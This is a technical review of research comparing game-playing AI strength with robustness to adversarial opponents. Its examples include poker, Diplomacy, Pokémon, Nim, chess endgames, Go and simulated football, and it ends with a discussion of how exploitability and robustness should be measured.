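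Act1 and Slumbot are the clearest pair for comparing results with exploitability. Slumbot did better in the competition, but not by a statistically significant margin. Moravčík and colleagues put Act1's exploitability about 1,300 below Slumbot's, but the highest figures in their table are 3,302 for Act1 and 4,020 for Slumbot, a difference of 718.

It is uncertain whether Act1 or Slumbot has the larger worst-case loss, because the figures are lower bounds. Local best response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot in four of the five settings, but won three times as much from Act1 when it could use all 56 bet sizes in every round. A stronger adversary might find a weakness that makes Act1 lose more than Slumbot does through any known weakness. The large gap between match margins and worst-case losses is much better established than the ranking of these two programs.

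### DeepStack

DeepStack played strongly and was hard for local best response to beat. In late 2016, it played 44,852 games against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game, nearly ten times what professionals consider a good margin. Eleven of the professionals finished the 3,000 games they had agreed to play, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant amount. In 2015, professionals had beaten Claudico, a program that solved a simplified game in advance, by 91 thousandths of a big blind per game.

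DeepStack calculates a new strategy for the exact cards and bets in front of it each time it has to act, instead of storing a complete strategy. It usually looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand after that. It can therefore respond to the exact size of any bet, whereas Full Cards' weakness was that it treated each bet as one of a few prepared sizes. DeepStack also takes into account the differences between its own similar hands.

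Local best response lost at least 383 a game to DeepStack in every setting in Moravčík and colleagues' table. This agrees with DeepStack's results against professionals and suggests that a better method of choosing moves improved both strength and robustness. However, DeepStack did not play the competition programs in these tests, so the comparison of strength relies on results against different human opponents.

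A loss by local best response is also weak evidence, on its own, that a program is hard to exploit. Before it used a wider range of bets, local best response did worse against Full Cards than against DeepStack in one of the two settings and about equally badly in the other. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might find weaknesses in DeepStack. These tests show only that DeepStack's exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every program.

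### SearchBot and repeated play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and they often need one another's support to make progress. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, a program for the version in which players can't send messages. SearchBot starts from a network called the blueprint, which was trained to imitate human players. On each turn, it considers some of the most likely orders for every player and searches for a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

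SearchBot played anonymously on a Diplomacy website and ranked 17th of 901 players. Its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% (one-seventh) for an average player. Gray and colleagues worried that people might learn to exploit it after enough games, so they also ran two robustness tests.

In the first, the two top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played repeatedly against six copies of the same program. They knew which program they were facing and could look for its habits. Over 35 games against each of three programs, they averaged 39.1% against DipNet (an earlier program that also imitated people), 22.5% against the blueprint, and 5.7% against SearchBot. The SearchBot score was well below one-seventh, even though they played it last, after practising on the others.

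The three programs rank in the same order in ordinary matches. A single blueprint player scored 20.2% against six copies of DipNet, and a single SearchBot scored 52.7% against six copies of the blueprint. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is therefore 1. Three programs is a small sample, but the differences between SearchBot and the other two are large.

In the second test, the researchers trained an adversary against a fast network they had trained to imitate SearchBot. SearchBot itself needed at least a minute per turn, which was too slow for training that takes millions of turns. A single adversary scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation and at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint. The imitation was harder to exploit than the blueprint, but the adversary still scored about three times the average for a seven-player game. The imitation plays worse than SearchBot,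 and Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable, but they did not measure this directly.

The experts' failure to exploit SearchBot is therefore encouraging but limited evidence that it is robust, because they had 35 games to find a weakness. An adversary program can practise for as long as its developers can pay for the computation.

Gray and colleagues also made a program that plays the best reply each turn on the assumption that everyone else plays like the blueprint. It scored 69.3% against six blueprint players, well above SearchBot's 52.7%. But the ranking reversed when the two programs played each other. A lone SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the program, while one copy scored 11.1% against six SearchBots.

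### Pokémon agents that adversaries beat almost every time

In the Pokémon Video Game Championships, each player brings a team of six creatures and chooses four for the battle, with two active at a time. Both players choose moves at the same time, and some of the creatures' statistics stay hidden. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 agents, including simple rule-based players, a language model, a network that imitated people, and several agents trained by playing against themselves or a pool of other agents.

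The researchers trained the learning agents with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams and calculated Elo ratings separately for each group. They then trained an adversary against the highest-rated agent in each group, starting each adversary from the network that imitated people. After three million training steps, the adversaries won about 100% of their games against all four agents.

The highest-rated one-team agent, with 1,768 Elo points, won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. It also won 96 of 100 games against the imitation network from which its adversary started, but after further training, the adversary almost always beat the agent. Strong human players could also adapt to the agent and beat it after enough games.

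These results clearly show that highly rated agents can lack robustness, but not whether ranking agents by rating agrees with ranking them by robustness. Angliss and colleagues attacked only the top agent in each group, and all four lost nearly every game to their adversaries. Lower-rated agents might have lost just as often, in which case exploitability would not separate any of the agents. The amount of training each adversary needed might be more informative.

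The highest-rated one-team agent also had a weakness that showed in ordinary results but not in its rating. By the Elo formula, it should have scored about 57% against the third-rated agent, which had 1,717 points, but it won only 17 of 100 games. The third-rated agent lost 62 of 100 games to another agent, which lost 83 of 100 to the top-rated one, so the three formed a cycle. Such cycles became less noticeable when the agents trained with more teams.

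The choice of teams also affected the agents' ranking. The best one-team agent won 92 of 100 games against the best 30-team agent when both used the team that the one-team agent had trained with, but only 33 with unfamiliar teams. The rankings of the top four agents under these two conditions had a Kendall's tau of −0.33. The unfamiliar teams were not designed to defeat any particular agent, so this isn't a worst-case test, but it shows how much the strength of an agent trained with one team can depend on the teams used.

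### Work from 2025 and 2026 that reports both measures

Researchers still rarely report both results against opponents and worst-case losses for the same agents. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice as calculating exact exploitability in medium-sized games and using match results in large ones. Where only matches are practical, studies usually lack results that would reveal a worst-case weakness.

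In the largest recent comparison of results against opponents and worst-case losses, the two measures broadly agreed. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested seven learning methods on a version of liar's dice and four small board games in which players can't see each other's pieces. The games have millions of distinct situations, but the researchers could calculate exact exploitability in less than two minutes.

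Across 7,000 training runs, three general-purpose learning methods produced the least exploitable players, and those players also matched or beat the others in games. Two of the methods designed specifically for such games did poorly on both measures. Rudolph and colleagues say that in complex games, even imperfect players with low exploitability tend to win reliably.

This supports the view that strength and robustness go together, though the test made agreement more likely in two ways. The players ranged from nearly perfect to hopeless, and any sensible measure should separate players that far apart. Rudolph and colleagues also used exploitability to choose which players entered the matches, so a player that was strong in matches but easy to exploit may have been left out. For the 2010 poker programs, the two measures similarly agreed on the clear losers but much less on programs that nearly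 tied.

Rubin's *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares more closely matched agents in Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game with hidden hands. ByteRL, which won the game's 2022 competition, is a network that plays without search. Rubin built an agent that samples possible cards for the opponent and plans its turn for each sample as if those cards were visible. In theory, this kind of search can produce exploitable play, because a real player can't adjust its plan to cards it can't see.

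Under the official time limit, Rubin's agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL. The same network without search won 26.8%. Rubin then trained one adversary against ByteRL and one against each of two versions of the search agent. The table shows each adversary's win rate after training stopped improving it.

| Agent under attack | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled sets of cards | 61.9% |
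| Search with 64 sampled sets of cards | 69.3% |

Rubin's search agent and ByteRL were nearly equal in matches where the search agent had to guess which cards were in the opponent's deck. Against a trained adversary they differed by 28 percentage points, but in those attacks the search agent knew the list of cards. With the list known, it scored 59.6% against ByteRL, so under the conditions of the attacks the more robust agent was probably also the stronger one. Rubin concludes that agents nearly equal in matches can differ this much against an adversary, but the figures support a somewhat weaker claim, that the gap in robustness was larger than the gap in strength.

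The version with more samples was easier to exploit than the one with fewer, but Rubin trained only one adversary against each, so the difference may be due to chance. Both versions searched less during the attacks than the official time limit allows. It is still unknown how well the agent that narrowly beat ByteRL would resist an adversary trained against it.

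## Small and solved games: winning play and correct play in every position

Perfect play is fully robust, so an engine that improved until it played perfectly would also be fully robust. Nobody can tell how close engines for full-size chess or Go are to that point, because nobody knows the right moves. Solvers can work out the right moves for some small games and for chess endings with few pieces, so researchers can count an engine's mistakes there.

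### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish a champion from an expert. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent when play begins from the usual starting position. An expert plays correctly in every position that legal play can produce. Every expert is a champion, but a champion may understand only a small part of the game if it can keep play within that part. They expect this to be impossible in some games, because the winning side can't restrict the opponent enough.

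A champion has zero exploitability, and an expert also has no adversarial positions. KataGo is not a champion in this sense because the cyclic attack beats it from an ordinary opening. Lan and colleagues' NoGo engine is certainly not an expert, but their experiment does not show whether an opponent could bring about the positions it misplayed.

### A worked Nim position

Zhou and Riis tested the distinction on Nim. The game starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule, the exclusive-or, identifies every winning move. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, written in binary:

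| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 5 (odd) |

The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. A move changes only one heap, so from an all-even position it always makes some column odd. From any other position, some move makes every column even again. Here the player has to flip the eights, twos and ones digits of a single heap. Only the heap of 9 becomes smaller that way, going from 1001 to 0010 (2), so the only winning move is to take seven counters from it.

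Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style engine on the game that starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the starting position, its policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. In the position above, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters, when the winning move is to take seven. Taking eight loses because the opponent can take the heap of 3, leaving two pairs of equal heaps, and then copy every move. More search didn't help, as the winning move got only one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of the first 4.2 million.

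An opponent who moves first can reach this position at once by mistakenly taking two counters from the heap of 7, and the engine fails to take advantage of the mistake. But the starting position is a win for whoever moves first, so even perfect play doesn't guarantee the second player better than a loss, and the engine's error adds nothing to its exploitability. When the engine moves first and takes the heap of 9, only 384 of the game's 3,840 positions can still arise, so it could be a champion while playing correctly in only about a tenth of the game's positions.

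### Why self-play networks find the rule hard to learn

The rule depends on whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s, a property called parity. Neural networks learn parity badly because seeing only some of the digits doesn't help predict it. Someone who sees most of a Go board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, but if one Nim heap is hidden, the others may give no clue. A network therefore can't start with a rough version of the rule and refine it.

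Self-play also mislabels some training examples. After each game, it labels all the winner's positions as winning, including those that were lost until the opponent made a mistake. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels can make a network predict parity no better than chance.

Zhou and Riis's engine got worse as they added heaps. With five heaps, the value network picked the right winner in about 90% of positions. With six heaps it was right just over 60% of the time, and with seven about 50%, no better than guessing. The seven-heap policy network was also little better than random. Yet the engine's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose in all three games, although with seven heaps it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis use this rating to measure champion-level play, but they define a champion as a player that holds up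 against every opponent, and games against earlier versions can't establish that.

Two control experiments suggest that parity is the main obstacle. In the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position. After the same kind of training, the tables picked the best move about twice as often as the policy network. They also tried a version in which each player owns certain heaps and may take only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which the policy network learned within ten rounds.

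### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu tested AlphaZero-style engines on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which they had exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

On a square Chomp board, the first player can win by removing everything except the top row and the left column, then answering each of the opponent's moves in one with the matching move in the other. The ordinary engine did this in the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. A player who knows only this strategy can win every game as first player on a square board without being able to judge most other positions.

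No comparably simple strategy is known for rectangular boards, where the ordinary engine's first move was wrong in all 120 games it played against itself. Kong and colleagues also trained a version on both self-play and the solver's moves. The table compares the two versions in 60 games from the starting position and in positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Version | Games without a mistake | Correct in random positions |
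|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | Solver-taught | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| | Solver-taught | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | Solver-taught | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

On the 10×11 board, the solver-taught engine played 60 perfect games from the start but chose a losing move in six of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it is weak in positions that its own correct play never reaches. On the 9×10 board the pattern reversed, with mistakes in 26 of 60 full games but none in the random positions. The samples are small and the boards differ, but success from the starting position did not reliably predict success in other positions.

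The experiment gives less evidence about playing strength, because Kong and colleagues report no matches against other opponents. Training was also short, at 10 rounds for Chomp and 20 for Connect Four. The Connect Four figures may make the play look worse than it was, because the solver prefers faster wins and the test seems to count slower wins as mistakes.

The Connect Four games also show how self-play can produce wrong labels. The ordinary engine's games contained 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them. In 2024, Riis proposed giving networks for such games several recent positions instead of only the current one. Kong and colleagues tried this on the rectangular Chomp boards, and it didn't help.

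### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) used them to check Leela Chess Zero's moves. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The paper compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training. The table shows each network's total mistakes across six kinds of four-piece ending, which together have 20.6 million positions where a mistake was possible.

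| Visits per move | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

Better training and more search both reduced mistakes, and neither increased the total in any of the six endings. At its best setting, Leela erred about once in 230,000 positions. In a sample from one difficult five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, it erred about once in 3,600 at the same setting.

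More search did not reduce mistakes in every subset. In drawn positions with a queen on each side, the strong network made about six mistakes at 400 visits, nine at 800 and six at 1,600. In one position with queen and rook against queen, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 visits, a drawing move with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again with more. The value network overrated the positions after the drawing moves, and the search relied on those estimates until it looked far enough ahead.

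When one setting has the better network and the other searches more, which one makes fewer mistakes can also depend on the ending. The strong network without search made fewer mistakes overall than the weak network with 1,600 visits. But the weak network with search made fewer in two of the six endings, including queen against rook, where it made 1,547 mistakes to the strong network's 4,011. Haque doesn't report which of these two settings would win a match.

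*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines at a nominal rating of 2,850. Without search, Stockfish made a mistake in 1.63% of won positions with a rook on each side, compared with 0.23% for Leela. With queen and bishop against a pawn, the rates were 0.40% for Stockfish and 1.14% for Leela. The rating is therefore not a reliable guide to which engine will make fewer mistakes in a given ending. In the four groups of positions that the study repeated with 400 visits, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed.

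Both engines have improved since these tests, so today's error rates are probably lower. Leela can also consult tablebases during play, which gives it the right result in the positions they cover even if its network has not improved.

### Go on small boards

Researchers can look for the same convergence in Go on small boards. Tseng and colleagues report that their characteristic attacks work only on boards of about 11×11 and larger. Go on an 8×8 board is tentatively solved. Engines may therefore be robust on boards small enough for them to play almost perfectly.

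But a small board also makes a cyclic attack harder to carry out, because the attacker has less room to build and surround a ring or to delay the capture beyond the reach of search. An engine could misjudge rings as badly as it does on a larger board and still be safe because nobody can build one against it. Near-perfect play could explain the safety only on a narrow range of board sizes, because the number of positions grows so quickly. Ignoring the rules about captures, there are about 10^30 ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty points on an 8×8 board, and about 10^57 on an 11×11 board, where attacks already succeed.

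### Five training methods in four games

*GARIP* (Savcı, June 2026) compared five ways of training agents by self-play. The plain method trains an agent against its current self. Three others also pull the agent towards a reference strategy so that it doesn't keep abandoning one style for another. The GARIP method uses an average of the agent's past versions as the reference, R-NaD uses a snapshot replaced at intervals, and MMD uses a fixed strategy. The fifth method, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against an average of its past versions without pulling it towards a reference.

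Savcı then froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. All the agents played without search. The table shows how often the adversaries won, averaged over eight training runs.

| Training method | Connect Four | Othello | Animal Shogi | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARIP | 43% | 55% | 43% | 92% |
| R-NaD | 44% | 67% | 52% | 89% |
| MMD | 76% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Plain self-play | 79% | 94% | 25% | 93% |
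| Fictitious self-play | 86% | 86% | 58% | 96% |

Savcı reports head-to-head results only for Animal Shogi, a simplified form of shogi on a 3×4 board. Plain self-play beat GARIP by 59% to 40% and R-NaD by 67% to 32%, and GARIP beat R-NaD by 60% to 39%. Plain self-play was therefore strongest, followed by GARIP and then R-NaD. The methods rank in the same order by resistance to a new adversary, giving a Kendall's tau of 1, though with only three methods this agreement could be chance. The other three games have no strength order to compare with their adversaries' win rates.

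As plain self-play continued in Animal Shogi, the adversary's win rate fell from 52% to 35% and then 28%. In Connect Four, it fell only from 90% to 82%. Savcı's explanation is that plain self-play converges in Animal Shogi but keeps cycling between strategies in Connect Four. If so, even in a small game, ordinary training brings robustness only if it converges. In Hex, agents trained by every method lost nearly all their games to the adversary, so the game adds little to the comparison.

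### Positions that training rarely visits

As an engine improves through self-play, it stops visiting positions that only weaker play would reach. According to Kong and colleagues, Trudeau and Bowling pointed out in 2023 that self-play from the opening also gives an engine too little practice in important positions later in the game. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, trains the engine more on those positions.

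Haque's results fit this explanation. Haque grouped endgame positions by the number of moves to mate. Without search, Leela's network made more mistakes in the groups with few positions, even when the mate was close. But the group sizes come from the tablebase, not from Leela's training games, so it isn't certain that Leela had seen fewer examples from the small groups.

Varied starting positions should help most when a network can learn the right answer but rarely gets the chance to. The changes in KataGo's judgement after training on rings suggest that many of its errors arose this way. The Nim results suggest a limit, because a network that can't learn the rule will keep making mistakes in new positions however varied its training is. Kong and colleagues didn't compare their solver-taught engine with Go-Exploit, so their results don't show how much of the engine's improvement could have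 come from varied starting positions without a solver.

### How near to perfection is near enough

A low error rate guarantees robustness if it holds in every position, not just on average. Suppose an engine has at most a 0.1% chance of making a result-changing mistake in any position. Over 40 moves, its chance of making at least one is at most 4%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, its exploitability is therefore at most 0.04.

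Suppose the 0.1% error rate is only an average. The engine might play perfectly in 999 positions out of 1,000 and always go wrong in the other one. An opponent who can steer every game into such a position could win every time, while ordinary opponents would seldom reach one.

An engine is safe from exploitation by any opponent only if it makes no result-changing mistake in any position an opponent can force on it. To have no adversarial positions either, it must play correctly in every position. Leela still makes only 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, but anyone with the tablebases can list them all. Nobody has tested whether an opponent could steer a real game into one.

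## How to measure robustness separately from strength

Most games have no tables of perfect play, so researchers have to find an engine's weaknesses in other ways. They can't infer its robustness from its existing rating because of the way ratings work.

### Why a rating cannot do the job

Suppose an adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games, KataGo beats a novice in 97%, and the novice beats the adversary in 97%. The first figure is close to the real result, and the other two are invented for simplicity. If all three meet equally often, each averages 0.97 + 0.03 = 1 point from one game against each opponent. Elo ratings stop changing once predicted totals match actual totals, which happens here when all three ratings are equal. Elo therefore predicts a 50% score for every pairing, even though one player wins 97% of the games in each.

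No other set of ratings could reproduce these results. A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of 604 rating points. To match the results, ratings would have to place the adversary 604 points above KataGo, KataGo 604 above the novice, and the novice 604 above the adversary, so the adversary would be 1,812 points above itself. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2018 that ratings can reproduce a table of results only if the leads implied by the scores add up to zero around every cycle of three players.

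If a second novice who plays exactly like the first joins the pool, the fitted ratings put KataGo 86 points above the novices and the adversary 86 points below them. The formula then predicts that KataGo will score about 73% against the adversary, even though the adversary wins 97% of their games. If the adversary leaves the pool, KataGo's lead over the novices grows to 604 points, and its weakness does not show in the ratings.

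### Ratings that allow for cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies. One adds a cyclic part to the rating. Besides an ordinary rating r, each player gets two more numbers, u and v, and the gap between players i and j becomes

gap = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + (uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ)

In the circle of three, every r is 0. Suppose the adversary has u = 26.4 and v = 0, KataGo has u = −13.2 and v = 22.9, and the novice has u = −13.2 and v = −22.9. For the adversary against KataGo, the gap is 26.4 × 22.9 − 0 × (−13.2), or about 604 points. The gap is also about 604 points in the other two pairings, so the formula now predicts 97% in all three.

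The researchers tested the method on results from seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Three of these programs formed a cycle.

| Pairing | Actual score | Elo's prediction | With the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

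Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the extended rating picked the right one in all of them.

The other remedy, Nash averaging, stops copies from distorting the scores. It finds a weighted mixture of the players in the table that no player or other mixture can beat on average. If there are several such mixtures, it uses the most even one. Each player's score is its average result against that mixture. In the circle of three, each player has a weight of one-third and scores zero. When the second novice joins, the two novices split one-third of the weight between them and everyone still scores zero, so KataGo no longer gains from the extra novice.

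Giving all three a score of zero does little to show which plays the best Go. Small changes in the results can also make the mixture change sharply. A more serious limit for measuring robustness is that both remedies only describe games already played. Balduzzi and colleagues say of Nash averaging, "garbage in, garbage out". Before anyone had trained an adversary against KataGo, no analysis of its match results could have revealed that such an adversary would win.

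### Keeping two scores

Another option is to report strength and robustness as separate numbers. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) does this for 43 programs, most of them from contests held in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and a program wins by predicting its opponent without becoming predictable itself. One score is the program's average winnings against the whole pool, and the other is its loss to the pool member that does best against it.

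Greenberg, the winner of the second contest, did well on both measures, winning 288 points a match on average and losing fewer than 4 to its toughest opponent. Phasenbott won 232 on average but lost 112 to its toughest opponent, while Shofar won only 152 but never lost more than 17. Among the ten programs with the best combined scores, Kendall's tau between the rankings by average winnings and by worst loss is just 0.11. Agreement is probably higher across all 43 programs, because the combined score is winnings minus worst loss, so a program with modest winnings makes the top ten only if it is hard to exploit.

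To check how much the pool missed, the researchers also trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 and recorded the largest loss that any of the eight caused. That loss averaged 420 points. The most damaging opponent in the ready-made pool caused an average loss of 316 points, about three-quarters as much.

### What each kind of test costs and proves

| Test | Main cost | What a failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
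|---|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | A pass through the entire game | The exact worst-case loss | Nothing about the worst case |
| Learned best response | Training an opponent for each engine | The engine can lose at least this much | Whether a better attack exists |
| Fixed adversarial positions | One search per position, once somebody has found them | The engine errs in these positions | Every other position |
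| Consistency checks | Two evaluations per pair of positions | At least one evaluation is wrong | Errors that the engine makes in both positions |
| Automated search for bad situations | Many short games or evaluations | Another player does better from the same situation | Situations that the search missed |

Exact exploitability is the only test in the table where a good result is a guarantee. The usual procedure, as *NashDreamer* (2026) describes it, is to query the network at every decision point in the game, then work through the whole tree to find each side's best reply. This is practical only for small games. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 3×3 was the largest board of Hex with hidden stones that fit the computing budget.

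Rudolph and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from even smaller games such as Leduc hold'em. In these games, a program meets the same few situations repeatedly and must learn a precise answer to each, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen. For large games, researchers usually fall back on match results, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *NashPG* for Battleship and no-limit hold'em.

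The learned best response method from Timbers and colleagues (2020) works in almost any two-player game. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. In card games, the attacker uses the victim's strategy to work out how likely each hidden hand is, then samples hands from those probabilities during its search. Each attack on a chess or Go engine used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In Leduc hold'em, the learned attack took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation, which took 30 millionths of a second. The method therefore makes sense only where the exact calculation is impossible.

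The amount of training an attacker needs is itself evidence of how robust its victim is. In Go, the attacker took much longer to find a winning method when its victim searched more, but it succeeded at every level of search the researchers tested.

Testing on a fixed set of positions takes much less compute, and every engine faces the same test. However, developers can train on the positions. For example, training KataGo on positions from one cyclic adversary made that attack fail but left the engine open to a new one. A set can also contain many near-copies of the same position, which give that position too much weight in an average. Nash averaging can correct for this by treating test positions as players.

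Consistency checks, like those on Leela and Stockfish, are cheap because they need neither a known answer nor a trained opponent.

### Searching for bad situations in simulated football

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) presented MADRID, a method that automatically searches for situations a given team handles badly in an eleven-a-side football simulator. They applied it to TiZero, the strongest program for this simulator at the time, which had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. For comparison, they used 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the simulator.

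1. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. For each area and each comparison team, it stores the worst situation found so far.
2. It picks a stored situation and moves the ball and the players slightly at random.
3. It plays out the new situation with the comparison team against TiZero, and again with TiZero on both sides. A goal for the side under study counts 1, a goal against it −1, and no goal 0. It averages four repetitions.
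4. If the comparison team beats TiZero's own result by more than in the stored situation, the new situation replaces the old one.

A perfect team would do at least as well as the comparison team, so the difference is a minimum estimate of how far TiZero falls short of perfect play. The comparison teams don't have to be good, and in random situations they did slightly worse than TiZero.

In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero, and in about 70% the weaker team scored against it. TiZero passed to teammates who were plainly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk past three of them and score.

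With only four repetitions, a search that keeps the highest of many noisy results will keep some that were high by chance. Replaying the stored situations with fresh random numbers would show how much of the difference is real. The test also sets the players' positions directly, so, like Lan's added stones, it doesn't show that an opponent could bring these situations about. Because most of the comparison teams are earlier versions of TiZero, a fair ranking of several football programs would need comparison teams unrelated to any of them.

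### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

An attack tests an engine against only one possible opponent, so the engine's worst-case loss may be much larger than the loss the attack causes.

In 2016 Lisý and Bowling measured the size of this gap on a poker strategy simple enough to analyse by hand. The player always calls, whatever the cards, and each side has 200 big blinds. A perfect exploiter waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely to win than lose. It does this in half of all hands, wins three-quarters of them and loses a quarter:

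½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand

Local best response, which looks only one action ahead, won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet in every round. It bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, even when cards still to come could make it lose. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last.

The table adds two other trivial strategies and shows how many big blinds local best response won per hand.

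| Options for local best response | Always call | Call half the time, otherwise raise at random | Random legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, every round | 0 | 7 | 16 |
| Fold or call only, last two rounds | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, every round | 34 | 23 | 39 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 49 | 24 | 81 |

Always calling looks perfectly safe in the first two rows, but more exploitable than calling half the time in the last two. Since every figure is a lower bound, the highest one in each column is the most informative. Even those figures don't establish which strategy is most exploitable, because a better attack might win far more than 24 from the strategy in the middle column.

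An attack can lose to an exploitable victim. Using only pot-sized and all-in bets, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per game to the program Full Cards. A full best response using the same bets would have won 90 thousandths per game.

The best attack also depends on the victim. Timbers and colleagues tested both methods in two-player hold'em. Against a player that always calls, their learned attacker found 69% of the true exploitability and local best response found 99%. Against a random player, the learned attacker found 99% and local best response found 65%. Running several attacks on each engine and reporting the most successful is therefore safer.

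When researchers try many attacks and report only the most successful, chance can push the reported result above the true value. In Lanctot and colleagues' tests, a player choosing uniformly at random appeared to lose about 9 points a match to its worst opponent, although no opponent can gain points from it on average. Researchers can avoid most of this error by choosing the best attack on one set of games and measuring it on another.

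Attacks give only a lower bound on how exploitable an engine is, so they are reasonable evidence that one engine is more robust than another only if the attackers tried equally hard against both.

### Three definitions that can disagree

Tseng and colleagues turned their three criteria for a robust Go engine into definitions in 2024.

An engine lacks human robustness if an observer who knows everything could pick a moment to hand control of the game to a person of ordinary skill, and that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The word "deliberately" excludes habits that happen to help, such as a beginner's unnecessary captures. Every engine the team tested fails this test, because an amateur could avoid the losing mistakes.

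Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games against an engine while using no more computation per move than the engine does. Any known attack gives only an upper limit on this, since somebody may find one that takes less computation to train. Which of two engines is more robust can also depend on the unit. The adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took more V100 days to train than the one that beat the vision transformer, so KataGo is more robust by that measure. The transformer is more robust if the adversary's training is measured as a share of the victim's own, because the transformer was trained so briefly.

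Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which an engine's results against an adversary improve as the engine searches more. The overall figure is the lowest such rate across adversaries.

These definitions can rank the same engines differently. Suppose three engines have one weakness each. The first falls for the gift attack, and the second falls for the ring attack with a nearly fixed shape. The effort each of these takes is based on the attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network. The third engine is imaginary and falls for a long opening trap that most amateurs would also miss.

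| | Gift | Ring | Opening trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an amateur avoid the mistake? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost of the adversary, in V100 days | 1,865 | 4,476 | 200 |
| Effect of more search on the adversary's wins | They fall sharply | They fall slowly | They hardly fall |

Only the engine with the opening trap is human-robust. The engine with the ring weakness takes the most effort to attack, and the engine with the gift weakness benefits most from extra search. The most robust engine is therefore different under each definition. All three would have nearly the same exploitability, because each loses most of its games to its adversary at some setting.

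### What a fair comparison needs

The attacker should use the same amount of computation against each engine and begin from the same starting point. Counting the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from makes a large difference to the total. Results also vary by chance, so several runs per engine, with a graph of win rate against computation for each, would be more informative than one final percentage.

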